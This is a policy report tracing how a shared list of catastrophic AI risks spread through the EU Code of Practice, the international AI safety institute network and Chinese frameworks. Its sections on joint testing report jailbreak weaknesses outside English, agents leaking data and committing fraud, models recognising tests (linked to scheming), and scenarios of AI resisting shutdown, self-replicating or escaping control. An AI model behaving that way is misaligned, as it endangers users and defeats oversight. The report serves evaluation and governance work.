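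Within about six weeks, companies used the same argument against two categories, discrimination and manipulation. Only discrimination came off the fixed list, so the argument can't have been enough by itself. One possible explanation is that the chairs already had doubts about listing discrimination, since the developers mention no similar question about manipulation. Another is that a group of companies opposed listing discrimination, whereas only Microsoft is known to have asked for manipulation to become optional. The chairs may also have felt that they could not demote a second risk after the protests in March.

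Google, Microsoft and the other developers did not ask in these papers to remove CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control from the list, which most large developers already covered in their own safety frameworks. But companies disagreed about the remaining categories. Commenting on the third draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face complained that the chairs had kept "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency.

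### Who could speak to the drafters

Developers had closed meetings with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the invitation list for special workshops. Around 350 other organisations, among them rights groups, small businesses and universities, had no access to these workshops. Participants told the investigators that they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

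Civil society groups could attend the general meetings, but they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said participants could react to comments only with emojis. The organisers held one workshop for civil society, after the third draft. Van der Geest said they told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

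The European Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson said nobody had received "structural favouring" and everyone had used "the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the third draft, in which the chairs list provider workshops as part of the process. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the number of organisations but not of the time each had with the chairs.

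There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, since developers know which tests they can run and the Code would be little use if they could not follow it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. But developers' knowledge of testing doesn't justify giving them special access to the decision on whether discrimination belongs on the list.

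The investigators' sources said that consultants helping the AI Office run the process reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters. One of the three consulting firms, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple among its corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The investigators found no evidence that the consultants had altered or left out anyone's comments on the risk list.

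Companies also had bargaining power because the Code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that some officials had made big companies' signatures the measure of the Code's success, which let companies use the threat of not signing as leverage. The US government added to the pressure in April with a letter opposing the Code.

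In June, the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton wrote to the Commission's president with more than 40 academics and organisations. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn* reports that they accused major developers of cutting back transparency and safety testing. A week later the Commission held two days of workshops to persuade companies to sign.

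### A shorter list, one set of rules or nothing binding

Companies that wanted a shorter list, such as Google and Microsoft, gave mostly technical reasons, though a shorter list would also have affected fewer everyday uses of their products. The joint paper also asked to make several mandatory parts of developers' risk assessments voluntary, such as considering how people might use a model.

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI mainly asked for one set of rules. A company with this aim may accept a risk category it would not have chosen. Meta has also asked for harmonisation. In its entry in the German register, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026), it calls for the Commission to revise the Code and make it consistent with related guidelines.

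Meta also came closest to opposing any binding list. In early 2025 it told officials that the second draft was "regulatory overreach". In another register entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes* (2026), it asks for a pause in applying the AI Act, which would have delayed the rules whatever risks they covered. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, blamed unresolved legal issues and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign*. Signing would also have meant assessing two kinds of risk that Meta's own safety framework did not cover, manipulation and loss of control, though Kaplan did not give that as a reason.

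The companies that signed with reservations did not object to the list either. Google's statement mentioned copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* describes both companies' reservations as strong, though xAI signed the safety chapter, with its four named risks, but did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. By then the drafters had moved discrimination off the list, so the companies had less to object to.

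Companies and investors have also spent heavily on American elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million. It campaigns for national AI rules instead of differing state laws, and chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Meta started its own committees to support industry-friendly candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

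These donations are better evidence of what donors think about state regulation than of which dangers they want on a list. A company that wants the same rules everywhere could support Leading the Future, and so could one that hopes Congress will override state laws and replace them with very little. Bores's bill covered CBRN weapons and conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it, but Leading the Future attacked the bill as a burden on innovation, an objection it could have made whatever dangers the bill listed.

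## Did joint work among government safety institutes create a common vocabulary?

Government safety institutes have agreed on a good deal about how to test AI models, but much less about which dangers to test for. An international network with ten members has published three joint exercises, mostly about data leakage, fraud and performance across languages. Cyberattack is the only danger on the shared list that they covered, which weakens the claim that the network spread the list. In their own joint tests, the British and American institutes covered more of the listed dangers.

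### How the network began

Ten countries and the EU agreed to build the network on 21 May 2024, the day companies announced the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they planned to exchange or jointly create "evaluations, data sets and associated criteria". The UK government said in a press release that they would "forge a common understanding of AI safety". But the statement doesn't name any dangers, so the countries still had to work out what that understanding would cover.

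Germany and Italy signed at Seoul but did not join the network. Kenya became the tenth member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair. A fact sheet on the launch from NIST, the American standards agency, lists three priorities: the risks of synthetic content (such as faked images), methods for testing models, and risk assessment. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million, all for research on synthetic content. The concerns included child sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation.

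On the same day, the US government announced a separate taskforce of only American agencies to test models for nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. American officials evidently didn't see the network as the main place to work on weapons.

Members also endorsed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which the EU AI Office coordinated with the UK, according to the European Commission. They adopted "advanced AI systems" as a common name for the models covered by four existing terms, including "frontier AI systems", "dual-use foundation models" (the term in President Biden's order) and the EU's "general-purpose AI models". They also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility, which apply equally to any danger.

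The network dropped "safety" from its name a year later. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, members confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the change on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK became the network's coordinator.

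### What the institutes tested together

| Results published | Led or run by | Models | Subject | Danger on the shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | None |
| Feb 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks in ten languages | None |
| Feb 2025 | UK | Mistral Large | Hacking tasks | Cyberattack |
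| July 2025 | Singapore | Two unnamed models | Data leakage and fraud by AI agents in nine languages | None |
| July 2025 | UK | Two unnamed open models | Hacking tasks for AI agents | Cyberattack |

In the November 2024 pilot of testing methods, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, each with eight worked examples, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They traced the gap to limits on the length of answers and to how their software picked out the final number, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. If results can differ this much on school maths, two countries that both report on "cyber capability" may be measuring quite different things.

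Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the language tests of February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Cantonese and Swahili, a model would warn the user but still give some of the harmful instructions.

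The UK ran the accompanying hacking tests, using one set of tasks from France and another named Cybench. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) calls it especially important that tests be sound in fields such as "cybersecurity, chemical and biological capabilities, and software R&D", but of these, the network's members tested only cybersecurity.

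The July 2025 exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. One task asked an agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better model passed about 46% of the leakage and fraud tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures understate how safe the models were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools. Incompetence could also raise a model's score. One model leaked less in Farsi than in English, and Canada's testers attributed this to its trouble following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

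### Why weapons and loss of control are missing

None of the three exercises tested for CBRN weapons, loss of control or mass manipulation. The institutes could have tested for weapons with benchmarks they were already using. Four of the categories in the language tests came from AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons that also has a category for indiscriminate weapons. Some of the fraud tasks came from HarmBench, which also covers chemical and biological weapons.

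Seah and colleagues explain that members chose fraud because criminals were already using AI to write phishing emails, and leakage because people were starting to give agents personal information to handle. The European Commission described leakage, fraud and cybersecurity as "priority risk areas" for the exercise. An outline by Korea's AI Safety Institute had also listed harmful content and bias as candidate topics. These choices make sense for countries that want to use AI agents soon, but a body set up to promote a list of catastrophic risks would not have made them.

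UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for withholding CBRN and cyber test data that could help an attacker. Members of the network may therefore have compared weapons tests privately, which could have spread the list among a few specialists without it appearing in anything the network published. The timing still suggests that the list did not originate with the network, because governments had named CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control a year before the network first met.

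Members saw signs that models knew they were in a simulation, a behaviour that other texts connect with loss of control. In English, one model seemed aware of it at least five times and the other at least twice. The California report had cited, as evidence of scheming, a study in which models recognised tests. The network's testers treated the same behaviour mainly as a sign that their tools were unrealistic, and recommended better imitations of real software. Both readings are reasonable, but they show that institutes and legislators' advisers can classify the same behaviour differently.

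### How a borrowed test brings a definition with it

To test whether a model can carry out a "cyberattack", a tester has to choose tasks, tools, a time limit and a scoring rule. In practice these choices define the term, which legislators can use without deciding exactly what a model must be able to do. An institute that borrows the test gets those choices along with the code.

The clearest case is Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles in which the player breaks into a system or cracks a code to find hidden text. In a July 2025 exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia used a version written by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), even though the US did not take part. The puzzles measure what a model can do alone, which fits California's definition of a cyberattack fairly well, but not how much it helps a human hacker, which the EU Code also covers. If the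 AI Office relied only on Cybench, it would in effect narrow the Code's cyber category without amending the text.

The choice of test also affects how serious the danger looks. With the standard prompt, one model solved about 10% of the Cybench tasks and 68% of those in Intercode, another set of hacking puzzles. The other model solved about 8% and 57%. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else they varied, including the prompt and the agent's tools. Officials who saw results from different benchmarks might therefore disagree about how well these models can hack and whether they need immediate restrictions.

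Sharing test material has not produced fixed labels for risks. Members took 251 prompts from CyberSecEval, a set Meta designed to find cybersecurity weaknesses in models, and counted them under "jailbreaking". In the agent tests, they counted phishing as fraud, while Meta's safety framework includes large-scale scams in its cyber category.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish members that contributed tasks or translations from those that set the framework, which includes "what counts as harm" and how to score it. In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the language tests and then wrote ten new fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation, for the agent tests. But Singapore ran those tasks, and members scored them within a framework that Singapore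 had led. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Kenya had chosen this role. Canada, a much richer country, had a similar role.

Scoring can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Members used AI models as judges and had people check the results. In one case, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Human graders rated the request malicious, but the AI judges rated it harmless. The AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country that adopted this automated scoring without local graders would identify fraud less reliably.

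### Two-country tests and agreements with developers

In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It then worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The two institutes published the results in November and December 2024.

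| Test | Biological | Cyber | Software and AI development | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strength of safeguards |
| UK and US: o1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Singapore and Korea: AI agents | No | No | No | Data leakage |

The British and American headings are closer to the companies' safety frameworks than to the state laws. They include AI development, which the companies' frameworks often cover as automated AI research, but they have no separate heading for loss of control and leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic published their frameworks in 2023, before either agreement, so the institutes may have adopted the companies' headings. The institutes may also have chosen them independently, since their specialists and the companies' worried about the same abilities. Either way, the agreements made some overlap likely,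 because an institute can compare its results with a developer's only if both test for roughly the same things.

There is some evidence that the pair's categories then reached the network. The network's statement of February 2025 includes "software R&D", which is unusual in a government list of national security concerns and closely resembles the pair's third heading. Both institutes helped with that exercise, so they are the most likely source. However, the category appears only in the introduction, and members ran no tests for it.

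Singapore and Korea used their partnership to study data leakage rather than catastrophic risks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) presents leakage as a key risk for organisations that use agents. The two institutes gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and checked for five kinds of leakage. An agent might, for example, fail to recognise a password as sensitive or send internal information to an outsider. Work between two countries can therefore spread the list of catastrophic risks, but only if both institutes already care about it.

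### From safety to security

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

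Both turns towards security favoured dangers in which a person misuses a model, but they affected loss of control differently. Lutnick's examples leave it out, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to include, because most of the evidence for it comes from artificial experiments. The British institute kept working on loss of control, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has a section on it that covers self-replication.

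The White House accord of September 2026 lists Lutnick's three examples in the same order, so its drafters may have started from CAISI's instructions. Three common terms are weak evidence of this, though. The accord's short list could also reflect the overlap among the signatories' own frameworks, and both explanations could be true.

CAISI also took on political aims that are not on the shared list. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI's work in the network should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives as well as how easily attackers could hijack them. The closest risk on the list to repeating these narratives is manipulation, but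 CAISI's measure concerns who made the model, whereas the EU Code's manipulation category applies to any developer.

### The terms that members did agree on

Since its name changed, the network has worked mainly on the language of measurement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting, including that evaluators should have clear objectives, report uncertainty and consider different languages. Members left open whether a test needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without that requirement, a test might not have to be about a danger at all.

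In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its glossary defines terms such as "sandboxing", "refusals" and "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show what it can really do. The glossary has no entries for CBRN weapons, loss of control or manipulation. The guide mentions "cyber misuse risk" once, as an example of something a tester might want to assess. It cites the EU Code's standards for valid testing, but not its four risks.

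The guide draws heavily on a NIST draft, and NIST says the members' earlier consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. Because the guide names its source, this is better evidence of influence than anything in the joint tests. But the members did not adopt all of the draft's terms. They decided to use the British institute's term, "capability elicitation", for what the draft calls "performance optimisation". The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) then presented the guide to Australian readers, so the terms have begun to appear on national websites.

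The guide's scope helps explain why it omits the dangers. Members limited it to tests that a computer can score. They left out studies of how much a model helps people, which testers need to find out whether a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen. They also left out tests of how a model tends to behave, which can show whether it would resist being shut down. Members plan to work on agents next and will have to decide whether an agent that escapes its test environment is a security fault, a measurement problem or a case of loss of control.

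## How did the list reach China and other countries outside the transatlantic group?

Every danger on the shared list now appears in Chinese documents, though mostly in non-binding ones. China's binding rules for AI developers mainly cover political content, discrimination and consumer protection. There is good evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory based its framework partly on Western models, and much weaker evidence that the national standards committee did the same. Korea, the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil have adopted less of the list than some English-language accounts suggest.

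The list's spread to China is the hardest to explain, because China isn't in the G7 and nobody from a Chinese institution led the drafting of the EU Code. But the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, so its officials had seen a version of the list before they wrote most of the texts below.

### What the Chinese texts cover

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and revised it a year later. The table also includes a regulation from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and two pledges by Chinese companies.

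| Date | Text | Status | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding | No | No | No | No |
| Sept 2024 | TC260 framework 1.0 | Guidance | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | Not compared | Yes | Not compared |
| Dec 2024 and July 2025 | Company safety commitments | Voluntary | None named | None named | None named | None named |
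| Sept 2025 | TC260 framework 2.0 | Guidance | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | Yes | Yes | Not compared |
| July 2026 | Shanghai and Concordia framework 2.0 | Voluntary | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sept 2026 | TC260 framework 3.0 | Guidance | Not compared | Yes | Yes | Not compared |

The first edition of TC260's framework covered two of the dangers. It said developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). The committee also considered that AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from humans, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) lists weapons misuse among the second edition's additions. This and DLA Piper's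 account can both be right, because the first edition could have restricted training data on weapons without naming weapons misuse as a risk.

The second edition also has a class of "derivative" risks from the wide use of AI, including lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and harm to education, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. It does not use a casualty figure like California's.

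TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface about automated cyberattacks and about models that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. The EU's Scientific Panel held its meeting on self-improvement less than a month later.

The Chinese company pledges set out procedures but, like the Seoul commitments, leave companies to choose which dangers to assess. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test models before release and throughout their use. In July 2025 the signatories added a promise to assess "the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields", which a company could take to mean biological weapons or fraud with a voice-cloning tool.

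### Missiles instead of radiological weapons

The TC260 weapons entry differs from the CBRN grouping in President Biden's order and the EU's recital 110. China Daily quotes the second edition's English text as "nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons", which includes missiles instead of radiological weapons. Sheehan and Singer summarise the entry as CBRN, which makes it look more like the American and European lists than it is. China's export controls have long covered nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology, so the drafters could have used that domestic grouping rather than adapting a foreign one.

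The same entry concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons, meaning that dangerous information gets out, not that a model escapes. TC260 also covers escaping models, and made preventing loss of control a principle in the second edition, so a search for "loss of control" would mix the two meanings.

The idea that people must stay in control of AI appeared in Chinese policy before any of the Western instruments existed. In 2021 China's science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This wording is general enough to cover a factory robot with a stop button. Zhang and colleagues say TC260 also acknowledges a more specific threat, an AI that evades its creators, gathers resources and copies itself. That scenario comes from AI safety research, much of it Western, so TC260's drafters or their advisers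 had probably read some of that research.

Political content is the most clearly domestic category. Under the Interim Measures, providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot that accurately described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would be a safety problem for a Chinese regulator, even if it manipulated nobody. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that seeking common ground on catastrophic risks can hide this difference, and calls parts of the Chinese state's view of safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

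### Whom the drafters cited

TC260 credits a Chinese source, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. Xinhua's announcement of the third edition, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the earlier editions as carrying out that initiative, and the preface names no foreign text. This is only weak evidence that the drafters didn't draw on foreign work, because a Chinese standards body has political reasons to cite a Chinese initiative whatever its staff have read.

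Other government-linked experts cite foreign work openly. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 code-writing models and rated two high risk. Zhang and colleagues note that its report refers to risk assessment frameworks from the EU, the UK and major developers. The institute's concerns included the "success rate for non-professionals in generating complete attack code", which is similar to the Western concern about helping novices.

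The evidence of borrowing is even clearer for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its 2024 paper *Towards AI-45° Law* proposes "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The yellow line is meant to "complement and extend" existing frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. The July 2025 framework has the same two lines. One of its red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and it recommends two American benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for testing. The citation of Anthropic is much better evidence of borrowing than the language about lowered barriers, which was too common by then to show it.

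The manipulation category can't have come from Anthropic, whose framework doesn't cover it. The Shanghai heading, "large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation", shares nearly all its words with the first two drafts of the EU Code. But the laboratory also had domestic reasons to include the category. Chinese researchers had already built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers psychological manipulation alongside CBRN and cyber threats. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that most of the models the laboratory tested reached the yellow zone for persuasion, while none did for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. After that result, the laboratory would have had good reason to keep the category even if the EU had never listed it.

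In November 2026 Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published a companion for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Z.AI had signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu.ai. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes its red lines from the Shanghai framework and cites the EU Code, the International AI Safety Report, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Frontier Model Forum and Meta's safety framework.

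Tse and colleagues' own contribution is in how to apply the list. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a developer can't monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it. They say developers should test what an expert could get out of the model after stripping its safeguards. In their view, the threshold also depends on how well a society can absorb the harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one country and not in another. They leave loss of control out of their analysis of open release because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that danger worse.

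Z.AI has already changed one release on similar grounds. In August 2026, citing dual-use risks, it gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. This release is better evidence of a change in conduct than any signature, but it is only one case.

### Scientists, reports and translations

Chinese scientists were discussing catastrophic AI risks with foreign colleagues before most of these texts existed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces these contacts. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings.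 Yao and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control".

Xue seems the most likely person to have brought the control category into Chinese policy, as an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. But Xue also chaired the body that published the 2021 norms, so the idea may have spread out of China as well as into it.

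In September 2024, Yao, Xue and others signed an international statement calling on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. TC260 released draft guidelines on emergency response that December, and in February 2025 a national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The scientists may have prompted these measures, but China has had a unified emergency system since the early 2000s and would have added AI to it sooner or later. The guidelines also contain little about the shared list, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

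People from Chinese institutions also worked on international reports. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was a writer, as she was again for the edition by Bengio and colleagues. Five of the 14 steering committee members for *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, came from Chinese institutions (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). They included Xue, Yao, Concordia's Brian Tse and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Bengio and the director of the Frontier Model Forum were also on the committee. Casper later commented on a draft of the framework Tse wrote with Z.AI.

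Summaries and translations reach people who do not attend these meetings. A Fudan University centre published an account of the 2026 international report in the month it came out (Liu and Yuan 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*). In May, Chinese authors cited the same report series when arguing that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. TC260 publishes its frameworks in Chinese and English, so foreign drafters can read them.

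Concordia AI appears at nearly every step in this chain. It also writes the newsletters from which many English-speaking readers learn about Chinese AI safety, so its role may look larger from abroad than it does in Beijing. Zhang and colleagues write that jurisdictions are reaching similar conclusions "independently", but their own group is international, with members from Tsinghua, Tongji, Fudan, Oxford and an American college.

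### The Chinese association

The UK and the US announced their safety institutes at Bletchley, and several Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. According to Singer and colleagues, the first public sign of this interest came at a Beijing conference in June 2024, when Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by the US-based physicist Max Tegmark. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and websites. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit.

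The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China abroad. It had no apparent role in testing models when Singer and colleagues wrote, though some members test them separately. A document from the launch describes foreign institutes as working on evaluation, research and standards. These are largely the three functions that the British institute set itself in 2023.

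The Chinese founders took up the same catastrophic risks as the first institutes, even though France and India had announced theirs a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. This choice fits the founders' own long-standing concerns better than a wish to copy the newest institutes. The government may have backed them for different reasons. Singer and colleagues think it mainly wanted a place in international discussions.

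The association's clearest domestic effect so far is on the company pledges. It convened the July 2025 plenary at which companies adopted the clause about abuse in frontier fields. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports a warning about CBRN misuse at the same plenary, but the clause did not name any weapon.

### How much of it is Chinese law

Very little of the list is binding in China. The Interim Measures require developers of public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment. A 2025 national standard that details these requirements has 31 risk categories, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* says China's first national AI security standards focus on current harms rather than frontier risks. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 mentions AI risks but creates no new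 duties for developers.

Legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the third edition of the TC260 framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. A Chinese developer that ignored it would therefore be taking a risk that an American company would not take by ignoring a think tank's template.

Chinese authorities also disagree about priorities. In a white paper on arms control, the central government linked AI to chemical dangers but didn't mention it in the sections on nuclear and biological weapons, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia suggests that officials may just have wanted to highlight China's part in a workshop on AI and chemical safety. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the leadership has put AI safety up for discussion but hasn't "made up their mind"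 about it. The subject has continued to gain prominence since then. China's AI regulator has flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### Korea, G42, India and Brazil

Some writers see worldwide agreement on the list. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control under the heading "The four risks nobody disputes". It draws on a report that proposes a global compact on those four risks, and cites laws, guidance and frameworks from China, Korea, the UAE, India and Brazil. The American state laws are an exception because they leave out manipulation, and the other examples are weaker evidence of agreement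 than they appear.

**Korea** has adopted the compute threshold and the procedure for managing risks, but not the list of catastrophic risks. Its AI Framework Act, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. As GCSP says, the Act covers very large models, with a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents, but the Act doesn't specify which catastrophic risks to look for. It does list sensitive uses in detail, such as medical care, hiring and loans.

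The example from **the UAE** is the safety framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and is not Emirati law. METR's comparison showed that it covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks, about half of GCSP's list.

**India** published voluntary AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They name loss of control, which the announcement of India's safety institute had left out ten months earlier, but they list it alongside bias and discrimination, failures of transparency and threats to national security. The government decided against a new AI law for the time being.

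**Brazil's** Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024, but a Brazilian bill also needs the approval of the Chamber of Deputies and the president to become law. GCSP says Brazil has "passed" a law but gives no date or title for it. The Senate's text is mainly about people's rights when AI systems make decisions about them, including protection from discrimination, and it also covers effects on workers. Even if it were in force, it should not be counted as agreement on catastrophic risks.

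### Where access and jobs come first

GCSP says that India and many countries in the Global South care most about who can use frontier models and on what terms. This priority is reasonable because a health ministry that can't afford a good model in its own languages is already worse off, while the danger of a model escaping its developer's control depends mostly on decisions made in California or Beijing.

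China has emphasised this concern more than Western governments have. It co-founded a UN "Group of Friends" on building AI capacity in developing countries, and its officials usually prefer to discuss AI governance at the UN, where those countries have votes. But people from those countries don't necessarily help write the documents that Chinese-led projects produce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits contributors from Smart Africa, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, an Arab technology organisation and a Brazilian university, but everyone in its writing group worked for a Chinese institution or the conference.

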